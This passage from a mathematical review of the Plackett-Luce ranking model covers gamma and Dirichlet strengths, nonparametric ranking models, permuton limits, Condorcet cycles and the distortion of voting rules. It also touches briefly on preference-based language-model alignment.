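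The share of any one alternative has a Beta distribution, with density proportional to u^(a−1) (1 − u)^((n−1)a−1). An alternative with share u comes first with probability u. Multiplying the density by u raises the first exponent by one, so the share of whichever alternative comes first follows a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and (n − 1)a. Its mean is (a + 1)/(na + 1). Pitman and Tran (2015), in *Size-biased permutation of a finite sequence with independent and identically distributed terms*, credit this result to Patil and Taillie, who stated it without proof, and prove it in two ways. (The last line of the second proof misprints a + 1 as a.)

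The table gives the average shares of the alternatives in the top three places of a ranking of 20. With equal strengths, every entry in the first three columns would be 5%.

| a | First | Second | Third | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 16% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 24% | 15% | 76% |

The alternative that comes first is often not the strongest. At a = 1, the strongest of the 20 has an average share of 18%, nearly twice that of the alternative in first place. The first-placed alternative's mean share, (a + 1)/(na + 1), is also the average sum of squared shares. These averages apply to voters who all share one draw of strengths. If every voter drew new strengths, all ballots would be equally likely across the electorate, whatever the value of a.

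### Breaking a stick

Removing the winner leaves n − 1 alternatives. Their shares, rescaled to add up to 1, again have a Dirichlet distribution with the same a, and they are independent of the winner's share. Ranking the rest is therefore the same problem with one fewer alternative.

We can picture the total strength as a stick of length 1. The winner's share is a random fraction W₁ of the stick, the runner-up's is a fraction W₂ of what remains, and so on. The fractions are independent, and Wₖ has a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and (n − k)a. At a = 0.1, the winner of a ranking of 20 takes 37% of the stick on average. The runner-up takes 38% of the remaining 63%, or the 24% in the table. This independence is special to gamma strengths. Pitman and Tran show that if the winner's share is independent of the total strength, the strengths must come from a gamma distribution.

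In a long list, the strengths of the alternatives still unranked also follow a gamma distribution, with the same shape a and a smaller scale. Once half the alternatives are ranked, the average strength of the rest is half the original average at a = 1 and about a thousandth of it at a = 0.1.

For a fixed a, the winner's average share of the total strength shrinks as the list grows. With a = 0.1 it is 37% among 20 alternatives, 10% among 100 and 1.1% among 1,000. Pitman and Tran prove more generally that if the strengths have a finite mean, the winner's strength approaches a fixed distribution as n grows. This is the original distribution with each strength weighted in proportion to its size. At a = 1, for example, the winner's strength in a long ranking averages twice the mean, however many rivals it has. The total strength grows in proportion to n, so the winner's share goes to zero.

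The top stays concentrated if a shrinks as alternatives are added so that na stays equal to a constant c. As n grows, the fraction W at every place then tends to a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and c, and the alternative at place k has an average share of 1/(1 + c) × (c/(1 + c))^(k−1). For c = 1 the averages are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the same as the shares of A, B and C in the five-candidate example. The random shares, in the order of the ranking, have the GEM distribution, named after Griffiths, Engen and McCloskey. The same shares sorted by size have the Poisson-Dirichlet distribution, and for c = 1 the largest share averages 62%.

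Both distributions come from biology. An observer who samples animals at random and writes down each new species is drawing from Marden's vase, with the species' abundances as strengths. Under these distributions, new species appear slowly, and so do new first choices among voters. With c = 1, 100 voters who share one draw of strengths put about 5 different alternatives first on average, and 10,000 voters put about 10 first.

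### Why heavy tails leave a few giants

Strengths drawn at random can also produce dominant alternatives, even without a small a. Suppose a strength exceeds x with probability x^(−κ), for x above 1. The largest of n such strengths is of the order of n^(1/κ), because we expect about one strength to exceed that level. If κ is above 1, the strengths have a finite mean, so the total grows in proportion to n and the largest strength becomes a negligible share of it. If κ is below 1, the mean is infinite and the total also grows like n^(1/κ). Most of the growth then comes from occasional new strengths that are far larger than the rest, and these make up a large part of the total however large n is.

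A lemma in *Spectrum of large random reversible Markov chains* (2009) establishes that for κ below 1 the sorted shares converge to a two-parameter version of the Poisson-Dirichlet distribution. *Limit Theorems Associated With The Pitman-Yor Process* (2016) gives an explicit formula for the limit. The i-th largest share is

Zᵢ^(−1/κ) / (Z₁^(−1/κ) + Z₂^(−1/κ) + …),

where Zᵢ is the sum of i independent exponential variables with mean 1. Since Zᵢ is roughly i, the strengths resemble i^(−s) with s = 1/κ and some noise added. We have already seen that a leader keeps a fixed share under that power law when s is above 1, which is the same as κ below 1.

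The alternative in first place has an average share of 1 − κ, which follows from the average sum of squared shares calculated in *Extreme value theory, Poisson-Dirichlet distributions and FPP on random networks* (2009). This is 50% at κ = 0.5 and 10% at κ = 0.9. Stick-breaking still works, but later breaks take smaller fractions of what remains, on average. At κ = 0.5 the first three places have average shares of 50%, 17% and 8%, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% for the GEM distribution with c = 1, so more of the strength lies far down the list.

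This matters when strengths come from random utilities through θ = exp(βu). If utilities have an exponential distribution with mean 1, then κ = 1/β, and giants persist however long the list gets when β is above 1. If utilities are normal, the strengths have a finite mean for every β, and giants disappear as the list grows. With a standard deviation of 1, the winner's typical share in a very long list is about exp(β²/2)/n, which is 7.4/n at β = 2 and 90/n at β = 3. Two populations with the same β can therefore behave differently as the list grows, depending on how often exceptionally good alternatives occur.

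### Rankings with no fixed list of items

There is no complete list of books, films or songs to rank, and next week's ranking may contain a title that nobody has ranked before. Caron and Teh (2012), in *Bayesian nonparametric models for ranked data*, extend the Plackett-Luce model to an infinite pool of items. They scatter the strengths at random along the positive line with density c exp(−w)/w. The integral of this density is infinite near zero, so there are infinitely many items, but almost all have negligible strength and the total is finite. Infinitely many independent strengths drawn from one distribution would have an infinite total, so the probabilities of drawing items from the urn would be undefined. The scattered strengths form a gamma process, and *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) notes that Kingman originally defined the Poisson-Dirichlet distribution from the same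 random points.

Caron and Teh estimate the strengths with an algorithm that alternates between drawing the exponential clocks' waiting times given the strengths and drawing new strengths given those times. Given the waiting times, the expected strength of an item already seen is the number of lists it appears in, divided by one plus the total time its clock has run. The expected combined strength of all unseen items follows the same rule, with c in place of the number of appearances. If each voter names only a first choice, the chance that the next voter after the first V names a new item is c/(c + V).

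Caron and Teh fitted a version with changing strengths to the *New York Times* weekly top-20 bestseller lists from June 2008 to April 2012. Over these 200 weeks, 249 titles appeared in paperback nonfiction and 916 in hardcover fiction. On average, a book keeps φ/(φ + 1) of its strength from one week to the next, where φ is a second parameter. They report φ = 85 and c = 7 for paperback nonfiction, and φ = 140 and c = 2 for hardcover fiction. These labels seem to be swapped, because a larger φ means slower change and a larger c means more variety, yet Caron and Teh describe hardcover fiction as the faster-changing list, and it had nearly four times as many titles. If we exchange the labels, the number-one book has an average share of about one eighth in fiction and one third in nonfiction.

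Bestsellers often enter the list high and then fall away, which the model fits poorly because its strengths change smoothly. Caron and Teh dealt with this by leaving each book out until it first appeared on a list. They did not compare the model's predictions with those of any other model.

*Bayesian nonparametric Plackett-Luce models for the analysis of preferences* (Caron, Teh and Murphy, 2012) applies the infinite pool to Irish school leavers, who could rank up to ten of 533 degree programmes in 2000. The programmes' strengths can differ between clusters of applicants. Separate gamma processes never have an item in common, so if each cluster had its own, two applicants who listed the same programme would have to belong to the same cluster. The paper avoids this by deriving every cluster's strengths from one parent set.

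The 53,757 applicants fell into 26 clusters of more than ten people, mostly defined by subject, location, or both. In a cluster of 1,835 future teachers, the three most popular programmes took 56% of first choices. Among 2,803 applicants for computing outside Dublin, the top three took 23%. If all 533 programmes were equally strong, any three would take 0.6%.

We can also use these estimates to test the gamma process. Caron and colleagues put c between 3 and 8, which implies that two members of a cluster agree on their first choice 11% to 25% of the time on average. But the shares they estimated for the Dublin computing cluster imply agreement only 3% to 5% of the time. One programme there has a share of 14%, and the next nine have between 3% and 5% each. Preferences in that cluster were much more even than the gamma process would lead us to expect. With 2,225 applicants, the data outweigh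 the gamma process assumption, but with a few dozen ballots they might not.

### The shape of a long ranking

To see the whole ranking at once, we can number the alternatives from strongest to weakest and plot each one as a point. Its horizontal coordinate is its position in the strength order and its vertical coordinate is its place in the ranking, both divided by n. The points would form a diagonal line if the ranking followed the strengths exactly, and would spread evenly over the square if all strengths were equal.

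Borga and colleagues found the shape of this cloud for large n. Suppose that the strength of the alternative at relative position x approaches f(x), a positive and finite function on the interval from 0 to 1, after any convenient rescaling. Then the cloud settles into a fixed density, called a permuton, which is the distribution of the pair

(U, F(E/f(U))), with F(t) = 1 − ∫₀¹ exp(−t f(y)) dy.

U is a position in the strength order picked uniformly at random, and E is an exponential variable with mean 1. The clock of the alternative at position U rings at time E/f(U). F(t) is the fraction of all clocks that have rung by time t, so F(E/f(U)) is the alternative's relative place in the ranking. F varies little by chance because the clocks are independent. Borga and colleagues use a standard bound to show that F(t) differs from its expected value by more than δ with probability at most 2 exp(−nδ²/2).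 For n = 10,000 alternatives and δ = 0.05, that probability is less than one in 100,000.

If strengths fall linearly, as n, n − 1, …, 1, then f(x) = 1 − x and F(t) = 1 − (1 − exp(−t))/t. Half the clocks have rung by t = 1.59. By then the strongest alternative's clock has rung with probability 80%, the middle one's with probability 55%, and the weakest one's with probability close to zero. These chances differ widely even though the strongest alternative has only 2/(n + 1) of the total strength.

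The cloud is also lopsided. The strongest tenth of the alternatives fill about 18% of the places in the top tenth of the ranking, while the weakest tenth fill about 63% of the places in the bottom tenth. The density is infinite in the corner where the weakest alternatives meet the last places.

The limit also determines how often small groups are ranked in order of strength. Two alternatives picked at random from a long list with linear strengths are in that order with probability log 2, about 69%. Three picked at random are in order of strength 37% of the time and in the reverse order 6% of the time, while with equal strengths each order would occur 17% of the time. The weakest of the three ranks last among them 62% of the time, and the strongest ranks first 52% of the time.

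Borga and colleagues prove that, under the same condition on f, any fixed number of alternatives next to each other in the strength order finish in all possible orders equally often, taken over the whole of a very long list. This happens because neighbours in such a list are nearly equal in strength. With geometric strengths, where each alternative is, say, half as strong as the one before, the stronger of two neighbours finishes ahead two times in three however long the list is, and no rescaling produces a positive, finite f.

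For any fixed a, sorted gamma strengths also approach a fixed f as n grows, so the chance that a random pair follows the strength order doesn't depend on n. It is 59% at a = 10, 75% at a = 1 and 94% at a = 0.1. Yet with 1,000 alternatives and a = 0.1, the alternative in first place has an average share of only 1.1%.

### How much of the strength order survives

The length L of the longest set of alternatives ranked in strength order is a more demanding measure than the order of random pairs. We find L by sorting the strengths into bands. For geometric strengths, L is proportional to n. For linear strengths, it is of order √n, because the largest band contains 63% of the alternatives and the later bands shrink quickly.

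Borga and Dubach also found the constant in front of √n for a broad class of decreasing profiles f. L is about 2K√n, where K is the largest value of

∫₀¹ √( f(t) u′(t) exp(−f(t) u(t)) ) dt

over all non-decreasing curves u that start at or above zero. The curve records the ringing times of a set of alternatives that stand in order, from strongest to weakest. For equal strengths K is 1. For linear strengths, the curve u(t) = 1.75 t/(1 − t) already gives 1.53, so L is at least about 3.06√n. Out of 10,000 alternatives, more than 300 then stand in order, against 200 for equal strengths.

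L can be of any order between √n and n. If each alternative's strength is a fixed fraction 1 − ε of the previous one, L is of the order of n√ε, as long as ε is well above 1/n. With ε = 1%, roughly a tenth of the ranking is in order, up to a constant factor.

L can grow faster than √n even when no alternative dominates the top. Borga and Dubach consider strengths of exp(−x^(−2)), where x runs from 1 for the strongest alternative down to 1/n for the weakest. The strongest has only about 4/n of the total strength, but L grows like n^(2/3) because the strengths near the bottom fall so steeply that they spread over many bands.

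### What the limits miss at the top

Borga and Dubach describe convergence to a permuton as "rather 'weak'", because it determines only broad properties, such as the frequency of ordered pairs, and not who fills the top few places. If we take the linear strengths and raise the leader's until it equals the total of all the others, the leader comes first on half of all ballots, however long the list is. The function f doesn't change, because one alternative out of n takes up no width in the limit. The cloud of points therefore has the same limiting density, and L changes by at most one.

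The same applies to the power law. With strengths i^(−2), the profile is f(x) = x^(−2), which satisfies the condition of the limit theorem. If we give the ten strongest alternatives equal strengths, the limit stays the same, but the leader's share drops from 61% to about 10%. The limit therefore does not determine the effective number of alternatives, the number that ever come first, or the chance that the favourites fill the top three.

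Even where the limit reflects an end of the ranking, it gets the probabilities slightly wrong. Borga and colleagues compared rankings drawn from the model with linear strengths to rankings made from random points of the limiting cloud. Using random points amounts to drawing the strengths at random from the profile f, so the weakest few are no longer in the exact ratios 1, 2, 3. Among 10,000 alternatives, the weakest comes last with probability 0.555 in the rankings made from the cloud, compared with 0.516 in the model.

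## What is proved about elections whose ballots follow the model

The results so far describe single rankings. An election combines many rankings, and its outcome depends on whether all voters share one set of strengths and on how many voters there are relative to the number of alternatives.

### One urn for the whole electorate

Suppose every voter draws a ballot independently from the same urn and all the strengths differ. Alternative i finishes above j with probability θi/(θi + θj), which exceeds one half exactly when i is stronger. In a large electorate, the proportion of voters who prefer i to j is close to this probability, so a majority prefers the stronger of any two alternatives. Majority preference therefore ranks the alternatives by strength, and the strongest is the Condorcet winner, the one that beats every other by majority. A Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and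 C beats A, cannot occur, because A would have to be both stronger and weaker than C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for any population whose pairwise preferences fit the Bradley-Terry rule.

Other voting rules pick the same winner. Plurality counts first places, which go to the candidates in proportion to strength. The Borda rule gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it, so i's average score per ballot is the sum of θi/(θi + θj) over all rivals j, which rises with θi. In the five-candidate example, the average scores are 3.24 for A, 2.60 for B, 1.87 for C and 1.14 each for D and E. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places. Strengths stay the same when a candidate leaves, so the rule removes the weakest remaining candidate each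 time and A wins.

The rules need very different numbers of voters to pick the strongest candidate reliably. Suppose a leader is twice as strong as each of 10,000 equal rivals. A voter prefers the leader to a given rival two times in three, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that V voters fail to give the leader a majority over that rival is at most exp(−V/18). With 220 voters, the leader therefore beats all 10,000 rivals, making it the Condorcet winner, with probability above 95%. Yet each voter ranks the leader first with a probability of only 0.02%, so those 220 voters will probably give it no first places. Plurality would need several hundred thousand voters to pick the leader reliably.

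A single urn leaves out lasting disagreements between groups of voters, which cause much of the contention in real elections. Two voters from the example disagree about A and B 44% of the time, but one voter who filled in a second, independent ballot would contradict the first just as often. Since no group has a lasting preference for B, the model cannot show how well a voting rule treats a minority.

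### Few voters and many alternatives

With few voters, chance can overturn the strength order. In the extreme case of equal strengths, chance alone decides every majority. In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Sauermann (2022) calculated the probability that a Condorcet winner exists when the number of voters is fixed at an odd number, 2k − 1, and the number of alternatives n grows. This probability shrinks like a constant times n^(−(k−1)/k). For three voters it is about 2.78/√n, which Robert May had already proved in 1971. That is about 28% for 100 alternatives and 3% for 10,000.

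The argument uses exponential clocks, all with rate 1. Suppose A's clocks on three ballots ring at the early times x₁, x₂ and x₃. A rival beats A if its clock rings sooner on at least two ballots. This has probability about x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, so the chance that none of the n rivals beats A is about exp(−n(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)). That chance is substantial when all three times are of order 1/√n, and they are all that early with probability of order n^(−3/2). Any of the n alternatives could be the winner, so the probability that there is one is of order n · n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2).

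*On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner* (Pittel, 2025) proves that when all n alternatives are equally strong, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists tends to zero as n grows, even if there are far more than n⁴ voters. For 100 alternatives, that means far more than 100 million voters. The probability falls roughly like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. (The faster rate quoted in *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does not match Pittel's corrected paper.) If the number of alternatives is fixed, the probability settles at a value between 0 and 1 as the number of voters grows, which is 91% for three equally strong alternatives. If one alternative has any fixed advantage, the probability tends to 100% instead, because the advantage stays the same while the random part of each vote share shrinks like one over the square root of the number of voters.

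Lin and colleagues show that when the number of voters is fixed and the list of equally strong alternatives grows, with high probability every alternative has some rival that all voters, or all but one, prefer to it. Small committees do much better. Given enough voters, there is very likely a set of three alternatives such that, against any outsider, nearly two thirds of the voters prefer at least one member of the set to that outsider. For a set of k, the share is nearly 1 − 1/k.

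A Condorcet winner can be less likely than it is under equal strengths. Sauermann considers voters who each pick at random one of the n rotations of a fixed order A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. With 100 alternatives and three such voters, a Condorcet winner exists only 3% of the time, the lowest figure for any distribution of rankings. Each alternative ranks above the next on 99% of these ballots, and A₁₀₀ ranks above A₁ on 99%. No single urn could produce them, because strengths cannot decrease all the way around a cycle.

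### Some cycle, or no winner

When strengths are unequal, a cycle can exist alongside a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four alternatives in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, while the fourth beats all of them. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, however, there must be a cycle. We can start from any alternative and keep moving to one that beats the current one. Because there are finitely many alternatives, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, which completes a cycle.

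Liu and colleagues prove that some cycle becomes almost certain under unequal strengths too. They fix the number of voters at three or more, assume that all voters draw from the same urn, and assume that all strengths lie between two positive numbers A and B that don't change as the list grows. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of voters and on the two limits. For three voters, or for five or more, their proof gives the explicit bound

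P(some cycle) ≥ 1 − exp(−(A²/6B²)^V × (n − 2)/3), where V is the number of voters.

The proof divides the list into groups of three. Different groups involve different clocks, so they are independent, and each group forms a cycle with at least some fixed positive probability. A long enough list therefore almost certainly contains a cycle.

The explicit bound is weak. With three voters and a strength ratio B/A of 8, it guarantees a 95% chance of a cycle only when the list has about 500 million alternatives. With 101 voters and a ratio of 2, the list must have about 10^140. The true probabilities are higher, because the proof counts only one way of assigning rankings to voters. For three voters and equal strengths, a direct count gives a 95% chance at 159 alternatives. Cycles appear among alternatives of similar strength when the list grows and the number of voters stays fixed. This is consistent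 with the majority order we found for large electorates, because there the list stays fixed and cycles disappear as the number of voters grows.

The same authors show that, under the same conditions, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls at Sauermann's rate, up to logarithmic factors, even if one alternative is much stronger than the others. They call this surprising, but it is less so given the previous sections, where a leader with a bounded advantage also loses its share of first places as the number of rivals grows.

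With three voters, a leader keeps a good chance of being the Condorcet winner as the number of candidates n grows if its strength relative to its rivals grows like √n. To keep a fixed share of first places, its relative strength must grow in proportion to n. For example, a leader 1,000 times as strong as each of 9,999 equal rivals comes first on only 9% of ballots. But a given rival finishes above it on one ballot in 1,001, and on at least two of the three ballots with a probability of about 3 in a million. Adding up over all rivals, the leader is the Condorcet winner with a probability of at least 97%.

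If strengths fall geometrically, cycles and a Condorcet winner often occur together. Suppose each of 300 alternatives is half as strong as the one before, and there are again three voters. Any three neighbours in the strength order form a cycle 2.5% of the time, so at least one of the hundred separate groups of three forms a cycle at least 92% of the time. Each voter puts the strongest alternative first with probability one half, so half the time at least two of the three voters do, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Majority votes therefore usually fail to give a complete ranking of the 300, though they often give a winner.

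### Three blocs and a lasting cycle

Cycles can persist in an electorate of any size once voters differ. Divide the voters into three equal blocs with these strengths:

| Bloc | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Voters in bloc 1 prefer A to B with probability 4/6, those in bloc 2 with probability 1/5, and those in bloc 3 with probability 2/3. The average is 23/45, or 51.1%. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Every ballot comes from a Plackett-Luce model, but the electorate has no Condorcet winner, and the cycle becomes more likely as the number of voters grows.

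The cycle is narrow because noise hides much of the disagreement. If voters ranked without noise, each link would win two votes in three. If neighbouring strengths within each bloc differ by a factor r, each link exceeds one half by

(r − 1)³ / (6(r + 1)(r² + 1)).

This is 1.1 percentage points at r = 2, 9.8 points at r = 8 and almost nothing when r is close to 1. The cube arises because a small difference in utility changes the chance of a preference almost in proportion, so with a lot of noise majorities follow average utility. Here A, B and C have equal averages, so the links depend on the small departure from proportionality. At r = 2, a poll of 1,000 voters would show any particular link reversed about 24% of the time.

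First-place counts don't reveal the cycle, because each candidate gets a third of the first places, just as with one urn and equal strengths. Whether real electorates contain such blocs, and whether statistical mixtures can recover them from ballots, are empirical questions.

### How much utility a voting rule can lose

When voters differ, the rules can elect different candidates. One standard for comparing the rules is the average utility of the winner. Suppose each voter gives every candidate a utility u between 0 and 1 and ranks the candidates by the model with strengths exp(βu). The utilitarian distortion of a voting rule is the highest average utility of any candidate divided by the expected average utility of the rule's winner. It is calculated for the worst possible population of voters, as the electorate grows without limit. A distortion of 3 means that, in this limit, the winner's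 expected average utility is at least a third of the highest.

Distortion research originally assumed that voters rank without error. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, were the first to study distortion with random ballots, including ballots from the Plackett-Luce model. In their setting, voters and candidates are points in a space, and each voter's cost is the distance to the winner. Strength falls as a power of distance, so each voter has a separate set of candidate strengths. When voters rank without error, the random dictator rule, which elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter, has a distortion of 3. This is better than the 5 of the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise contests. When strength is one over the squared distance, Copeland's distortion is at most 2, while random dictator's grows at least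 as fast as the square root of the number of candidates.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, carried the idea over to utilities. If each voter answers only one pairwise question, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

because different populations can give the same answers. A randomised rule called maximal lotteries attains this value. It chooses a lottery over candidates that no other lottery beats in pairwise votes. In the three-bloc cycle, it gives each candidate a chance of one third. Gölz and colleagues also showed that Borda's distortion is at least about β and at most of order β².

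Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, closed most of that gap. For β of at least 1, they proved that Copeland and Borda both have a distortion of at most

β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many candidates there are. This is twice the value above. They also proved that plurality's distortion is at least about min(e^β, n)/2 − 1 when n is at least 4 and β is at least log 4. The table compares the bounds for 1,000 candidates. For scale, our five-candidate example corresponds to β = 2.08 once we rescale its utilities to run from 0 to 1.

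| β | Maximal lotteries | Copeland and Borda, at most | Plurality, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 73 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 499 |

Less noise makes the guarantees worse because the rankings then reveal less about how strongly voters feel. With β = 5, a voter who rates X 0.1 above Z ranks X higher 62% of the time, and a voter who rates X a full point above Z does so 99% of the time. Across many voters, these frequencies help distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. As β grows, both percentages approach 100 and that information disappears. Without noise, in the usual setting where each voter's utilities add up to 1, the distortion of Copeland and Borda has no finite bound. Plurality's distortion is of order n², the best possible order for a rule that does not randomise.

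The benefit of noise depends on every voter having the same β. Only the product βu can be inferred from rankings, so if β varies between voters, the rules give careful voters more weight.

The proof for Copeland starts from the slope of the logistic curve that gives pairwise probabilities. Let W be the winner and B the candidate with the highest average utility. A voter with utilities w and b ranks W above B with probability at most 1/2 + βw/4 − cb, where c = (1 − e^(−β))/(2(1 + e^(−β))). Here β/4 is the curve's steepest slope, and c is its average slope between utility differences of 0 and 1. If a majority prefers W to B, the average of βw/4 − cb over voters can't be negative, so B's average utility is at most β/(4c) times W's. This is half of the bound.

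Copeland can elect a candidate W who loses to B only if W beats some candidate Y who beats B. Using the inequality twice would give a bound of order β². Alipour and Goyal instead consider an imaginary candidate whom every voter rates 0. Because W beats Y, the imaginary candidate's vote share against Y is at least 1/2 minus β/4 times W's average utility. Because Y beats B, that share is at most 1/2 minus c times the amount by which B's average exceeds Y's. So if Y's average is less than half of B's, W's average is at least 2c/β times B's. If Y's average is at least half of B's, applying the inequality to W's victory over Y gives the same bound.

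Populations that come close to the bound look strange. In one of Alipour and Goyal's constructions, with a large β, about 9% of voters rate Y at 1, B slightly lower and W at 0. Another 9% rate B at 1, Y at 0 and W at 0.2/β. The remaining 82% rate W at 0.2/β and both others at 0. This large group barely cares, but it prefers W by about 55 to 45, which is enough for W to beat Y. With small adjustments, Y beats B and B beats W, so each candidate wins one contest. Because Copeland ignores the size of each victory, a tie-break can then elect W, even though B's average utility is about β times W's.

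This difficulty extends to any deterministic rule that uses only pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision. Alipour and Goyal build a three-candidate cycle whose rounded margins are all equal. Such a rule can distinguish the candidates only by their names, so it elects the poor candidate under some assignment of names. The distortion of every such rule is therefore at least about 5β/8 for large β.

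These are worst cases, and a ratio of averages can exaggerate a small loss. In the three-bloc example, the averages are equal, so picking any of the three loses nothing. Alipour and Goyal point out that voters in the model respond to differences in utility, whereas distortion measures a ratio. If everyone rates one candidate 0.02 and another 0.001, the ratio is 20, but at β = 5 the worse candidate still gets nearly 48% of the vote.

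Gölz and colleagues studied how to train language models on people's comparisons of answers. The standard method fits one Bradley-Terry model to everybody, which amounts to Borda when nothing restricts the choice of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal guarantee to many overlapping groups of users at once by letting the lottery depend on each person's groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone faced the same lottery.

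### How a spoiler wins under plurality

Plurality performs badly because similar candidates split their supporters' votes. In Alipour and Goyal's example, a small minority of voters rates candidate W at 1 and every other candidate at 0, while the majority rates W at 0 and all n − 1 others at 1.

Suppose there are 100 candidates, β = 5 and the minority is 2% of voters. For a minority voter, W has strength 148 and each of the 99 others has strength 1, so W comes first with probability 148/247, or 60%. Majority voters almost never put W first, so W gets 1.2% of first places overall. The other 99 candidates share the rest equally, at just under 1.0% each. In a large electorate W therefore wins under plurality, with an average utility of 0.02 against 0.98 for every other candidate, which is a distortion of 49. Copeland would not elect W, because W would get less than 3% of the vote in a pairwise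 contest against any other candidate.

The size of the minority that W needs depends on both β and n. When n exceeds e^β, the weak candidates together outweigh W even in its supporters' urns, so a supporter's chance of putting W first is roughly proportional to e^β/n. But the share of votes W needs to beat each rival also falls like 1/n, so the minority needs to be only about 2/e^β of the electorate, however large n is. When e^β exceeds n, supporters put W first more than half the time, and a minority of about 2/n is enough. These two cases produce the min(e^β, n) in the bound. Alipour and Goyal also prove an upper bound of e^(2β)/β, so plurality's distortion is finite for any fixed β.

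Random dictator's distortion has no such upper bound. Alipour and Goyal prove a lower bound of nearly n for large β, using an example in which each voter has a different favourite, rated 1, and everyone rates B slightly below 1. Almost every ballot ranks the voter's own favourite first, so the rule elects someone whom hardly anyone else wants. The distortion also grows with n when β is fixed and all voters agree. If they all rate one candidate at 1 and the rest at 0, that candidate's share of first places is e^β/(e^β + n − 1), and the distortion is one divided by that share. At β = 2 with 100 candidates, the distortion is about 14. Copeland, Borda and plurality would all elect the best candidate here.

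Using last places as well as first places does not solve the problem. Under the plurality veto rule, each voter places a token on their first choice, and then voters take turns removing a token from the candidate they like least among those who still have one. The last candidate with a token wins. Without noise, no deterministic rule has a lower distortion in the metric setting, but in the Plackett-Luce model plurality veto's utilitarian distortion is at least (β log n)/6 over a wide range of β. The proof uses an election in which half the voters rate the best candidate very slightly below all the others. With 400 candidates, each rival is then only 1.4 times as strong for those voters, yet the best candidate comes last at least 2.6 times as often as it would with equal strengths. It loses because its vetoes outnumber its first places.

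### What pairwise questions leave out

Copeland and Borda need only pairwise results, which are easy to collect, but measuring how divided a population is may require more. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) use a "plurality matrix", which lists, for every subset of alternatives, the proportion of voters who rank each member first within it. Pairwise results are the entries for subsets of two. In general, larger subsets add information. For every k, there are two populations whose entries are the same for all subsets of up to k alternatives but differ for some subset of k + 1.

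The Plackett-Luce model removes this difficulty. The proportion of voters who rank i first within a subset S is θi divided by the total strength of S, so the ratios between strengths determine the whole matrix. The odds of i over k equal the odds of i over j times the odds of j over k, so n − 1 well-chosen pairs are enough to find those ratios. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that a similar result holds when the candidates lie along a known line, such as left to right in politics, and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favorite in either direction.

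One measure that becomes available is the variance of an alternative's place in the ranking. Let p(i; S) be the proportion who rank i first in S. Then

Var(i) = Σ p(i; ij)(1 − p(i; ij)) + Σ [p(i; ijk) − p(i; ij) p(i; ik)],

where the first sum runs over every rival j and the second over every ordered pair of different rivals j and k. Subsets of three appear in the formula, so pairwise data are generally not enough to compute it. Under the model, we can fill in the missing terms. Candidate A in the five-candidate example has p = 8/12 against B, 8/10 against C and 8/14 against both, and so on through the other pairs, which gives a variance of 0.83. "Divisiveness" works the same way. It compares i's Borda score among voters who prefer i to j with its score among those who prefer j to i, and averages the gap over all j. It also needs subsets of three in general and only pairs under the model.

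This saving depends on the assumption that there is one urn, which a study of disagreement should be testing. Suppose half the voters have strengths 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half have 1, 2 and 4. Every pair splits evenly, so equal strengths fit the pairwise data perfectly, and the formula gives each alternative a variance of 0.67. In fact, A and C each take 36% of first places and B takes 29%, and the variances are 0.71 for A and C and 0.57 for B. An analyst could not detect the error from the pairwise results. The three-bloc cycle is easier to detect, since no single set of strengths can produce a cycle of majorities in a large electorate.

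Asking about three alternatives at a time would reveal the two blocs, but it takes more voters and more questions per voter. One method is to have each voter compare two alternatives and then compare the preferred one with a third. According to Ouaguenouni and colleagues' formula, estimating all the pairwise entries for ten alternatives to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 74,000 voters answering one question each. Estimating all the entries for subsets of three takes about 230,000 voters answering two each. A study meant only to check the model can ask about far fewer subsets, because one group of three whose first choices don't match the pairwise odds is enough to rule out a single urn.

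## Elections simulated with the model

The distortion bounds describe worst cases in very large electorates. Researchers study how voting rules behave in more ordinary elections by generating artificial ballots and counting them. The three studies below all use VoteKit, a Python package from the Data and Democracy Lab, a research group that works on redistricting and electoral reform.

### Names first or slates first

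VoteKit's *General Vocabulary* groups voters into blocs and candidates into slates, usually with one slate for each bloc. For each slate, a bloc has a preference interval, which lists the candidates' shares within that slate, and a cohesion parameter, which is the weight the bloc gives to the whole slate. The shares in each interval add up to 1, and so do a bloc's cohesion parameters.

Suppose a bloc gives its own slate X a cohesion parameter of 0.75 and the rival slate Y the remaining 0.25. Within slate X, candidates X1, X2 and X3 have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The three Y candidates are equally strong.

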